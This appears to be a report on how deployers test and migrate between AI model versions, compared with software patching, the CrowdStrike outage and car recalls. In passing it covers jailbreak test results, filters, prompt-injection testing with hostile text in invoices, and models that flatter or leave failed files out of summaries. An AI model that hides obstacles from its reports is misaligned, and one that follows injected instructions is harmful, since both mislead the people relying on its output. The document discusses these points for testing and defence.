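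In tests by an outside partner of Anthropic's, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the testers used any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. The partner rated Fable 5's safeguards above those of every other model it tested, including Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A public bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws, produced no *universal jailbreak*, one that works across many requests, in over 1,000 hours of testing. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief early test. Mythos 5 has the same weights without the cyber filters, so Fable 5's results are weak evidence about whether its weights are safer than an older model's.

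A provider could put similar filters in front of an old model, which would protect every deployer pinned to that model without changes to their code. Filters are therefore an alternative to a forced upgrade for problems that show up in a request or an answer. But new filters can block legitimate requests that used to work, so a pinned deployer would experience them as a silent update unless the provider gave notice.

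False alarms are common enough to matter. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's filters to be cautious. They were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but for a while they sent most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8. A research company that had upgraded to Fable 5 for biology would often have received the older model's answers anyway.

Filters also can't repair faults that look like ordinary answers. A classifier can recognise a request for help with a cyberattack, but it can't tell that a summary has left out a photograph unless it knows that the photograph failed to open. It also can't teach the model to read an exclusion clause correctly. As SecureBio notes, attackers may get round filters, and providers switch some off for trusted customers. Protection then depends on the model's own refusals.

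Instructions can help with some problems that filters can't fix. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce GPT-6.2's tendency to leave out obstacles. An insurer could add a similar rule to its system prompt, such as requiring every summary to list the files the assistant could not open, and use ordinary software to check that list against the claims file.

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high risk, so it can be stricter with those users without a new model. When GPT-6.2 proved easier to jailbreak in testing, OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz considers this a partial fix.

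Some faults need different weights, though not necessarily newer ones. OpenAI fixed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 by restoring the previous version. A rule that always required the newest weights would have needed an exception to allow this.

### Withdrawing a model in an emergency

If neither filters nor an older version can contain a danger, the provider may have to withdraw the model. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams gave the first full account of how a provider should prepare for this, drawing on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. They described several measures to take before switching the model off as a last resort. A provider can block particular users, limit how often people call the model, remove a feature or ability, or forbid a use.

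O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommended that developers keep control over access to their models, set up teams and plans in advance for correcting deployed models, and establish with the businesses that use their models that such corrections are allowed. They excluded models with published weights, since a developer cannot control downloaded copies.

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for a different reason. On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using them, effective immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. In the terms of *Deployment Corrections*, the government had asked for a restriction on some users, but Anthropic could only comply through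 a shutdown.

Fable 5 had been on general release for only days when it was suspended. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts the suspension as 19 days. The model returned on 1 July with new safeguards, and McCann warned businesses to expect changes to access. A customer who had just finished testing Fable 5 before the suspension therefore had reason to test it again.

A writer at ServeTheHome, a technology site, lost a software project that Fable 5 had been handling well. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were still available but were much less accurate at the work. This is one person's account of one project, but it shows that an older model may not be an adequate fallback once a product depends on something only the newer one can do.

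The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish their users' nationality. For the insurer, that could mean asking employees, and perhaps customers, about their citizenship before letting them use the claims assistant.

Anthropic made this withdrawal because of the government's order, not because it had decided to fix a flaw, so the withdrawal is poor evidence of how a provider would weigh the danger of a flaw against the disruption to customers. It is better evidence of the harm of giving no notice. On 12 June Anthropic's customers had no time to test a substitute, whereas an ordinary retirement would have given them at least 60 days.

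An insurer that had moved to Fable 5 that week would have lost its claims assistant unless it had kept a working fallback, while one still on Opus 4.8 could have carried on. Fable 5's filters also relied on Opus 4.8 to answer the requests Fable 5 was not allowed to, so Anthropic could not have retired the older model without finding a substitute. Withdrawing old versions quickly prevents some attacks, but it leaves the provider and its customers with fewer alternatives when the newest version fails.

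## How can a deployer test a new model before switching?

Benchmark scores don't show how a new model will handle an insurer's own claims, so the insurer has to compare the versions itself while both still run. A careful migration has six steps:

1. Record how the current model handles real cases.
2. Write down what must not change.
3. Run the old and new versions on the same cases.
4. Adapt the prompts to the new model and test again.
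5. Send a small share of live traffic to the new model and watch the results.
6. Increase that share, or go back to the old model.

Many projects seem to skip most of this testing. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched code shared on GitHub for changes that moved projects off models withdrawn by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Kim estimates that 82% of these migrations came after the shutdown date, and the median one came 39 days after it. Only 4.5% of the 5,139 change descriptions mentioned a test suite. Some teams may have tested without saying so, and only 40% of the late changes looked like repairs to a live product. Still, some failures had gone unnoticed, as in one project where a breed-identification feature always answered "Golden Retriever" because its error handling hid the model's withdrawal.

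### Recording the old model's behaviour

Before the old model is retired, the insurer should save a sample of real requests with that model's answers, the prompt, the settings and the date, because it can't collect more of those answers afterward. Claims handlers should mark which answers were right.

A random sample will be mostly easy claims. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends sampling by request type and difficulty, and adding cases similar to any failures in the live product. Commey also suggests including pairs of requests that look alike but need different answers. For the insurer, one claim might involve a neighbour's tree that fell in a storm, and the other a tree that the customer cut down.

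### Requirements, risk groups and gates

Chishti and colleagues propose a three-part framework. A *production contract* lists what the model must do, with a measurable threshold for each requirement. The team groups test cases by type of risk and scores each group separately. A *compatibility gate* compares each score with its threshold and blocks the switch if any group falls short. The team then reviews the failure, either changes the prompt or workflow or stays on the old model, and tests again.

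Their example is an assistant that writes code for business systems. Its database code must pass more than 95% of the tests, including the mandatory ones. Its structured data must always follow the required format, and its code must have no security violations. The insurer could set similar rules for reading exclusion clauses, writing payout figures and protecting other customers' claims. Scoring each rule separately prevents better answers to easy questions from making up for a leaked claim.

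The researchers' small trial on Claude models used 25 prompts covering login functions, data checks and structured output. They judged the answers partly with automated tests and partly by inspection. Login and database functions stayed stable across versions, while structured output changed more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data.

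This shows that a team can write such requirements and find violations, but not that the gates would protect a live product. The researchers set their thresholds by intuition, and they say nobody yet has a good way to measure how much of a model's relevant behaviour a set of prompts covers. Running each prompt only three to five times also misses occasional faults. A model that breaks the format one time in ten will pass all five runs 59% of the time.

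Thresholds can also block good models. Suppose the gate requires 190 correct answers out of 200, and the old model's true pass rate is exactly 95%. The old model would fail about four times in ten by chance. The insurer should therefore run the old model through the gate several times before using the gate to judge the new one.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the old model handles 95% of claims correctly and the new one 90%. The insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting that fall (the test's *power*), and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The standard formula for comparing two pass rates gives the number of cases each version needs:

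```
n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.925 × 0.075) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10))² / 0.05²
  = (0.730 + 0.312)² / 0.0025
  ≈ 435
```

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The 0.925 is the average of the two pass rates, and the square roots measure how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall in pass rate, detecting a small fall takes many more cases.

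| Fall in pass rate | Cases per version |
|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 141 |
| 95% to 90% | 435 |
| 95% to 92% | 1,059 |
| 95% to 94% | 8,158 |

Commey gives a similar rule of thumb, 400 to 600 cases per version to detect a five-point difference, but suggests only 50 to 200 for the set a team runs on every change. The insurer would miss the fall from 95% to 90% slightly more than half the time with 200 cases, and almost three times in four with 100.

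The cases must also be independent. Running 87 claims five times each gives 435 answers, but less evidence than 435 different claims would, because a model that gets a claim wrong once will probably get it wrong again. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, warns that treating repeated answers as separate cases makes the result look more certain than it is.

Repeated runs still help identify which claims have changed, because single runs miss many real changes. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question would give fairly consistent scores.

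Testing both versions on the same claims can reduce the number needed. Suppose that in every hundred claims, the new model gets six wrong that the old one got right, and one right that the old one got wrong. Accuracy still falls by five points, but a test that compares the answers claim by claim needs only about 218 claims. If the two versions' mistakes are unrelated, it needs about 437, so pairing gains nothing. Small gaps are hard to confirm with or without pairing. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined seven pairs of models that were within two points of each other on a public leaderboard. For six of the pairs, none of the four statistical tests it tried found a clear difference.

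### Rare failures need a different test

Suppose the new model reveals another customer's details once in every 1,000 claims. A test of 435 claims has only a 35% chance of including one such failure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the insurer would need about 3,000 claims without a failure. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a doubling from one to two in 1,000, it would need about 23,500 claims per version.

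The insurer can find a rare fault with fewer tests by creating the conditions that cause it. Suppose one photograph in a hundred won't open, and in those cases the new model hides the problem one time in ten. The fault affects only one claim in 1,000, but if the insurer tests 29 claims with broken photographs, it has a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. To test for prompt injection, it can put hostile instructions in test invoices.

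These tests only find failures that someone has thought of. To prevent the worst outcomes, the insurer can also use ordinary software to check every answer, such as a rule that blocks any payment above the approved amount. The rule works regardless of how often the model fails, and the insurer can keep using it with the next version.

### Choosing a replacement

A deployer may have several models to choose from. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint says it has had to make this kind of switch about once a year for every product built on a withdrawn model.

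Verint started with eleven models that had passed its checks on privacy, licensing, bias and cost. It dropped two that could not follow the required output format, three whose gain in correctness was too uncertain, and one that answered too slowly. It then chose models from the remaining five that covered all its regions and needs.

The researchers also checked their automatic graders against three people who marked a sample of answers by hand. On Verint's test questions, a grader from a widely used toolkit accepted about 69% of the wrong answers, while Verint's own grader, which could see the full source text, accepted about 38%. The researchers then included the grader's error rate in the comparison between models, which made the results less certain but reflected the uncertainty more accurately. The error rates are rough because the sample contained few wrong answers.

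Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest estimated correctness, but it cost more and was unavailable in three of the four regions outside the United States that Verint listed. Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for work that involved files. On Verint's own questions, Qwen3-32B's estimated correctness was 9.8 points above the old model's, with a 90% interval from 4 to 16 points. The forced migration gave Verint a better and cheaper product, at least in English, the only language it tested.

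The replacement's retirement date matters too. AWS (2026) offers a tool that suggests replacement models and leaves out any within 90 days of their end of life. That cutoff is short, since a team that needs two months to test a model with 91 days left would get only about a month's use from it.

### Adapting the prompts

A prompt written for one model may not suit the next. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at Tursio, whose software turns business questions into database queries. Tursio's prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5 preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and inferred less. For a question about "the last three months", for example, it left out the instruction to sort by date.

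The team revised its prompts, adding explicit rules and examples, until GPT-4.1 passed every test. The 100% pass rate is therefore weak evidence of how the model will do on new questions. The insurer can avoid this problem by setting aside some of its cases and testing on them only once, after it has finished the prompts.

A team at Verint tried rewriting a prompt with the model maker's advice, with an Amazon tool and with an automatic optimiser, but none of the rewrites clearly beat the original on both sets of test questions.

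Research on automatic adaptation is also mixed. *PromptBridge* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that a method that learns to convert prompts written for one model into prompts for another consistently improves accuracy. Amazon's *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that, on a task with 128,000 labelled examples, automatic translation matched prompts written by experts with 97% less manual revision. Instructions about meaning carried over reliably, but rules about output format needed separate work for each model.

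Using another model's tuned prompt unchanged is less reliable. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), it lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4% on a language-reasoning test. But in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), borrowed prompts helped four models on chess puzzles, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose accuracy rose from 14.5% to 17.6%.

Prompt changes that look sensible can also make a model perform worse. When Commey added general good-practice rules to the prompt of a small Qwen model that answered questions from documents, it went from passing 26 of 30 tests to passing 9. After editing a prompt, the insurer has to rerun every group of tests, including those the edit was not meant to affect.

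### Sending a little live traffic

Test cases come from past requests, so they may miss new kinds. The insurer can first give the new model copies of live requests without showing anyone its answers. It can then let the model handle, say, 5% of claims. If the insurer receives 20,000 claims a month, the new model would get about 33 a day and take about 13 days to reach 435 claims. Someone still has to check its answers, because live claims don't come with known correct ones.

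Assigning each claim to one model version is safer than assigning each message separately. According to *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), the effect of changing models during a conversation depends on which model wrote the earlier turns and which one takes over. The insurer would therefore learn little about either version from a conversation that mixed them.

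The insurer should decide in advance what would make it switch back, such as a single leaked claim or a set rise in complaints. It also needs to keep the old model usable. Amazon can cut off customers who stop calling a Legacy model, so Barking Iguana warns that "a rollback nobody exercises" may not be there when needed. Leaving a few claims on the old version until the migration is complete prevents this.

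### Sending doubtful cases back to the old model

The insurer might use the new model and send only risky claims to the old one. Risky claims are hard to identify, though, because no single warning sign that Sheng and Lu tried worked for every kind of task.

On multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence was a weak warning sign, with an AUC over all questions of 0.59 to 0.63, not much better than guessing. On one test, the AUC was 0.82 to 0.85 when counting only questions the old model had answered correctly, but in live use nobody knows which questions those are.

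The best signal also differed between Sheng and Lu's three trials of sending answers back. On school mathematics, sending back the answers with the lowest confidence caught 40% of the regressions, while a measure of disagreement between the versions caught 27%. In the Gemma code trial, the only one with a clear net gain, low confidence caught none. Sheng and Lu picked their signals after seeing the results. A deployer would have to choose a signal using marked cases from its own upgrade, so it would still need to build a test set even with fallback.

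If the new model would answer 75 of 100 doubtful claims correctly and the old model 70, sending those claims back to the old model loses a net five correct answers, no matter how many regressions it fixes.

Most of these signals are unavailable on a hosted model, so the insurer can instead run both versions and have a person review any claim where the outputs differ. This roughly doubles the cost of running the model, misses cases where both versions make the same mistake, and works only until the old version is retired.

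### What a migration costs

The code changes are usually small. Kim found that the median migration added 14 lines and touched two files. The median was six added lines for programs that only send prompts, 63 for agents and 693 for products built on a fine-tuned model. These figures cover only the code, not testing or grading.

Testing a new model can take from a few days to a couple of months. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, which would have used up all of the 60 days' notice that Anthropic now gives. Its later migrations took a couple of weeks, once it had a standard procedure and a set of 110 test questions. AWS estimates two days to two weeks for a migration that follows its own method, though it has an interest in making a move to its platform look easy.

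Grading may cost more than running the models. Testing 435 claims on two versions, three times each, produces 2,610 answers. At Commey's rough prices, grading them would cost at least $2,600 with people and between $26 and $130 with a model. A model's grades need to be checked against people's, as Verint's experience shows. Commey also advises using a grader from a different family than the models being tested, because models tend to rate answers like their own more highly.

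Larger tests need far more computing. Xu and Wu used 135,000 requests to compare three models. Agents are especially expensive to test because each task involves many steps. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a study of agents playing puzzle games, a single evaluation of every saved version of the agent software cost $16,130, and nine more rounds would have cost about $145,000. A deployer comparing two models would have fewer versions to test, but would still have to choose between paying for repeats and accepting uncertain results.

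### Who can afford it, and who could share the work

A large insurer can spend a few thousand dollars and several weeks of staff time on a test. A shop with a chatbot on its website probably can't collect 435 marked cases. The shop may have to depend on the chatbot's supplier, which can spread the cost of one careful test over many customers. Verint's system, for example, serves dozens of companies. A small firm that built its own tool could at least test for a short list of failures it can't accept, and have a person check important answers for the first few weeks.

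Providers could reduce the duplicated work by publishing each model's regressions as well as its improvements. Xu and Wu released every answer they collected, so others can score them by different rules without paying to run the models again. If a provider did the same for each release, a deployer with strict formatting needs could see a drop like GPT-5.6 Sol's before switching. But providers have little commercial reason to publicize regressions, and public test questions would not cover the insurer's exclusion clauses. The insurer would still need its own tests, though the published results would help it decide what to test.

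Providers could also keep both versions available for longer. Kim found that 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models, which were withdrawn at short notice, were late, compared with 13% of migrations from an OpenAI service withdrawn with a year's notice. Kim concludes that longer notice helps, and that providers would lose few customers by giving it, since only 8% of projects switched to another company. This conclusion leaves out the cost of keeping old models running.

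The evidence that longer notice prompts earlier migration depends heavily on that one OpenAI service. Developers had to rewrite code to move off it, which may itself have made them plan ahead. For four other OpenAI retirements with about six months' notice, 59% to 97% of migrations were still late. A longer overlap gives careful deployers time to test, but it doesn't make others start. Kim also suggests that providers include a warning in the replies of any model due for retirement, so the notice reaches the running product even when nobody reads the emails.

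## What does software patching show about forced updates?

Most of the developers in Kim's study replaced a withdrawn AI model only after it had stopped working. Software companies have had the same trouble for decades, because many users put off installing *patches*, which are changes to a program that repair a fault. Some companies now install patches without asking. Their experience is the longest record of what forced updates achieve and of the damage faulty ones cause.

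### Browsers that update themselves

In 2009, the Chrome browser looked for a new version every five hours and installed it silently, while Firefox prompted its users to update and Opera made them reinstall the whole program. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, Duebendorfer and Frei (2009) compared how quickly each browser's users updated. A browser reports its name and version each time it requests a page, so they could count versions in anonymised logs from Google's web servers. For each browser, they tracked the share of users of the same major version who had the newest minor version in the 21 days after its release.

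By the end of those three weeks, Chrome had reached 97%, Firefox 85%, Safari 53% and Opera 24%, according to Frei's *New Browser Security Paper* (2009). Dark Reading's *Google Chrome Update Scheme Beats Firefox, Safari, Opera* raised the question of bias, since Duebendorfer worked for Google. The ranking is still believable because the browsers that left less work to their users ranked higher.

The study covered only small updates within a major version, so it can't show how people would react to a large redesign that arrived silently. This limit matters more for AI models. The study also measured how fast updates spread, not how many broke something.

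### Attackers have sped up

Organisations still patch slowly. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at flaws that the US government lists as under active attack. Organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of them, while the median flaw came under mass attack within five days. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time between a patch's release and the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. That average covers only flaws that attackers first used after the patch came out, and attackers never use most flaws.

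In October 2026 attacks began before the patch was released. On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that, with one of the flaws, PHP could leave half-finished data behind if a request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment, and later treat that data as valid.

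*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempts to exploit the flaws began on 17 October, four days before the release, and that mass activity started soon after the release. Details had leaked by then. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif mistakenly published a video of its own attack. The foundation also accused another company, Chainguard, of shipping the fix before the agreed time, which let attackers study it while other users were still waiting.

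Researchers at the security company Wiz said that AI tools let a single researcher do the work of building an attack in a week, when it would once have taken an expert team months (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*).

How quickly a site got the fix depended heavily on who ran its servers. Operators who managed their own servers spent the day working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the package, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Customers of the hosting company Upsun who used its standard PHP setup did not have to do anything. Upsun announced in *Critical PHP security patches* (2026) that it was automatically redeploying their applications on patched versions, starting with PHP 8.2 and later.

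Many other servers may never get the fix. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 showed a version the project no longer supports and only 85,000 showed the newest. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might not receive a patch.

The known damage was smaller than the alarm suggested. By late October, researchers had confirmed successful attacks but seen no mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects later reports, including one of a campaign that took control of 25 servers. According to an explanation Tsai links to, the numbers are low because the attack has to hit the same slot on a server twice, and on a busy site other requests keep changing the order. Known break-ins are an incomplete count,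 though, because attackers could also steal passwords from a server's memory without running any code.

### The case for waiting

A patch can itself be faulty. An organisation that installs it on the first day may break its own systems, while one that waits gives other people time to find the fault. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) calculates the best time to patch. As LWN's *When should one apply security patches?* describes it, the expected cost of a bad patch falls as the days pass, the expected cost of an attack rises, and the best time is where the two curves cross.

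Here is a simple version that adds the two costs together:

```
C(t) = F × p × e^(−t/τ)  +  A × r × t
```

`C(t)` is the expected cost of installing the patch after `t` days. `F` is the cost of installing a faulty patch, and `p` is the chance that a new patch is faulty. `τ` (tau) sets how long it takes to discover faults. `A` is the cost of a successful attack, and `r` is the chance of a successful attack on any given day.

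Suppose one patch in six is faulty, and a faulty patch would cost the insurer $60,000 in lost work. With `τ` at 10 days, about 95% of faults come to light within a month. A break-in would cost $1 million and has a 0.02% chance of happening each day.

| Days waited | Cost from a faulty patch | Cost from attacks | Total | Total if attacks are ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
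| 7 | $5,000 | $1,400 | $6,400 | $19,000 |
| 16 | $2,000 | $3,200 | $5,200 | $34,000 |
| 30 | $500 | $6,000 | $6,500 | $60,500 |

The total is lowest where one more day saves exactly as much in faults as it adds in attack risk:

```
t = τ × ln(F × p / (A × r × τ)) = 10 × ln(10,000 / 2,000) ≈ 16 days
```

The two curves cross a little earlier, around day 13, where the total is only about $100 higher. In the last column, waiting a day adds $2,000 in attack risk and saves at most $1,000 in faults, so the insurer should install the patch immediately.

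The one-in-six figure comes from the 2002 study. Adam Shostack, one of its authors, wrote in the mailing-list thread *Microsoft and Security* that vendors eventually replaced about one patch in six, mostly within about 30 days. Beattie and colleagues concluded that the best times to install a patch were 10 and 30 days after its release. That advice was suited to the attacks of 2002, but given Mandiant's five-day figure, waiting ten days would now be dangerous for a server open to the internet.

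Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later built a richer model for large organisations, which may need different schedules for their staff's computers and their networks. But waiting helps only if somebody else installs the patch first. If every insurer waited 16 days, nobody would find the patch's faults in the meantime.

The formula also counts only the insurer's own losses. An attacker who takes over its server may use it to attack other people, and the insurer has no financial reason to count their losses. Including those losses would make the best day to patch earlier, which is the main economic argument for compulsory patching.

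### How often patches go wrong

Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. Nearly 5% of the fixes harmed the software, and 7% failed to fix the vulnerability completely.

A patch that breaks the software is a reason to wait, but an incomplete patch is a reason to install the next one too, since a partly fixed vulnerability is usually better than an unfixed one. If the insurer uses 5% in the formula instead of one in six, the best day moves from day 16 to day 4.

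After an incomplete fix, developers may wrongly believe the software is safe (Woo, 2025). Such fixes can go unnoticed for a long time. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) examined cases where developers repaired one module but overlooked others with the same mistake. Its search tool found two previously unreported incomplete fixes in Linux.

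PHP's emergency fix was also incomplete. Four weeks later the project patched seven more critical flaws, one of them left over from the PHP2Shell repair, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Another was much less urgent because attackers could trigger it only under an unusual combination of settings and code, and PHP had left it for the regular release, according to Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026). People who installed the October fix promptly had to patch again in November, but they were better protected during the most dangerous weeks than those who waited.

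Fear of a bad patch had also delayed the October fix, a delay the PHP Foundation calls "a structural failure". A PHP developer saw the first signs of the memory problem in 2024. Every repair the security team considered risked breaking existing programs, making servers easier to knock offline, or forcing many add-on developers to change their code. Nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the flaw, and the team decided by consensus, so the work stalled repeatedly. On 11 August 2026, Calif and OpenAI both reported the same underlying fault with proof of its severity, and the fix took ten more weeks.

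### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches company computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a small, faulty update to Falcon on Windows machines around the world. Falcon runs so deep inside Windows that a fault in it can crash the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted.

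CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that could no longer start were unable to download the correction. Staff had to go to each machine, start it in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file. On encrypted computers, they first had to find a recovery key. Hospitals postponed procedures, and the airline Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion.

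CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. It releases new versions of the program itself, which it calls the sensor, and several times a day it can send content files that tell the sensor which new behaviour to look for. Its later analysis traced the crash through these steps:

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor that could read a new type of content file. The file format had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
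2. The first content files of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never looked for the missing value.
3. A file sent on 19 July was the first to specify a value there.
4. CrowdStrike's checking tool contained an error of its own and passed the file.
5. The sensor tried to read the 21st value, reached into memory that did not belong to it, and brought Windows down.

Many customers had tried to protect themselves against this sort of accident by setting Falcon to stay one or two versions behind the newest sensor, so that others would encounter any faults first. But the setting applied only to the sensor, and CrowdStrike sent content files to all customers at once. In July, even a sensor two versions behind was newer than February's and had the same mismatch, so those customers' computers crashed too.

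CrowdStrike treated the two channels differently because attack methods change within hours, and a customer that held back detection rules for a month would lose much of the protection it was paying for. That was a good reason to send the update automatically, but not to send it to every machine in the same hour. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of them first, about 85,000 computers would have crashed, and it could have stopped there. The company has since introduced staged rollouts for content files and let customers decide when to receive them.

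A deployer that pins a model is in much the same position as those customers, because the provider can still change the layers around the weights for everyone at once.

### Security fixes without new features

Some software makers let customers stay on an older version and still get security fixes. This version, called a *long-term support* release, receives repairs but no new features. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, publishes one every two years and maintains it for five years.

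PHP similarly gives each new branch two years of general bug fixes, then two years of security fixes only. In October 2026, a company still using PHP 8.2, first released in December 2022, could close the PHP2Shell holes by moving to 8.2.35, without taking on the language changes in three later branches. The emergency release for the newest branch, 8.5.12, was larger, with 90 fixes in 29 components, according to The Dev Dispatch's *PHP 8.5.12 veröffentlicht* (2026). Anyone who installed it for the two urgent repairs also got dozens of unrelated ones.

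Long-term support creates extra work for maintainers, who have to adapt each fix to several older versions of the code. It also ends eventually. PHP 8.2, for example, loses security support on 31 December 2026, ten weeks after the emergency. The PHP team provided basic fixes for three branches it no longer supports, but each user, or whoever supplies their software, had to apply them.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

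The European Union has written the distinction between fixes and features into law. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. It tells manufacturers to:

- install security updates automatically by default, where this suits the product, with an easy way to opt out and the option to postpone
- provide new security updates separately from feature updates, where that is technically feasible
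- issue security updates without delay and, in nearly all cases, free of charge
- keep handling vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time than that.

The rule on automatic updates has exceptions that resemble Beattie and colleagues' argument. According to the Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, the rule does not apply to components meant for other companies' products. It also does not apply where users would not expect them, as in professional networks and industrial plants, where an automatic update could disrupt operations.

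However, the Act lets a manufacturer that has released a substantially modified version of its software stop fixing older versions, provided that users can move to the newest one free of charge and without extra cost to adapt their systems. The Act therefore guarantees users a security fix, but they may have to upgrade to get it, even if they want to stay on the version they tested.

The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The rules on updates take effect on 11 December 2027, so they did not yet apply during the PHP emergency.

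The Act has limited reach over AI models. It covers remote computing only where the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it to work. It will generally cover an app that customers install, but not a chatbot that they use only through a website. A model maker covered by the Act could also argue that separating a safety fix from other changes is not technically feasible.

### Can a model receive a narrow fix?

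Software rules can separate security from features because most security patches are small. Li and Paxson compared security patches with over 6,000 other bug fixes, a set described in Li (2018), and found that the security patches changed less code.

A provider can try something similar with a model by training the existing weights a little further on examples of the fault. OpenAI apparently did this to restore GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals in biology. But SecureBio's biology tests can't show whether the repair also changed how the model reads an insurance policy.

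Researchers have tried smaller changes. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues altered the weights in one layer of a GPT model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Akshat Gupta and colleagues found in 2024 that as such edits accumulated, models lost earlier edits and got worse at other tasks. Most safety faults are also harder to locate than a single fact. A tendency to leave obstacles out of a summary, for example, could show up in any subject.

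Software can also have faults that are hard to fix. PHP's memory flaw was in code that nearly every request uses, and its maintainers spent two years looking for a fix without side effects and failed to find one. Most faults in a model's weights are probably more like this flaw than like an ordinary security bug. But the PHP team could inspect its code to see which programs a fix might break, whereas a model provider has to find side effects by testing, and it cannot test what every deployer does.

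Waiting also helps less when the update is a new model. A software vendor replaces a bad patch, so a customer who waits a month may get a better one. A model snapshot doesn't change after release, and other customers' complaints may reveal little about how it handles the insurer's exclusion clauses. Waiting therefore hardly reduces the risk of a regression unless the insurer uses the time to test.

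Attack risk also differs, because attackers can find the hole a patch fixes by comparing the old code with the new, whereas a new model doesn't reveal how to break its predecessor. Taking two months to test a model is therefore usually less dangerous than taking two months to install PHP's October fix. The exception is when someone has published an attack that works on the old model, such as a line of text that makes the claims assistant approve any invoice. The daily risk would then jump, as in the last column of the table, and the insurer would need a fix that day, most likely a filter outside the weights.

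A provider that keeps an old snapshot of a hosted model running and improves the filters around it already offers something close to long-term support, but for a much shorter time. Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own API for 14 months, while PHP 8.2 will have had four years of fixes.

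## What do car recalls delivered over the air show?

PHP's maintainers could publish a fix but could not make anyone install it. When a fault makes a car dangerous, an American car maker has a legal duty to tell the government, write to the owners and repair the car free of charge. More and more of these faults are in software, and makers can often repair them with an *over-the-air update*, which sends new software to the car wirelessly. Car recalls therefore show what happens when the law makes a company update systems that people already depend on. Some of the recalled software relies on neural networks, as language models do.

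### From complaint to free repair

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, oversees recalls. Suppose drivers report that a car sometimes brakes hard for no reason.

1. The maker or NHTSA investigates. The fault is a safety defect if it creates an unreasonable risk.
2. The maker files a report within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about the defect. This Part 573 report, named after the regulation, identifies the cars and describes the danger and the planned repair. NHTSA publishes it.
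3. The maker writes to owners by first-class mail within 60 days. If the repair isn't ready, it sends an interim letter and a second one later.
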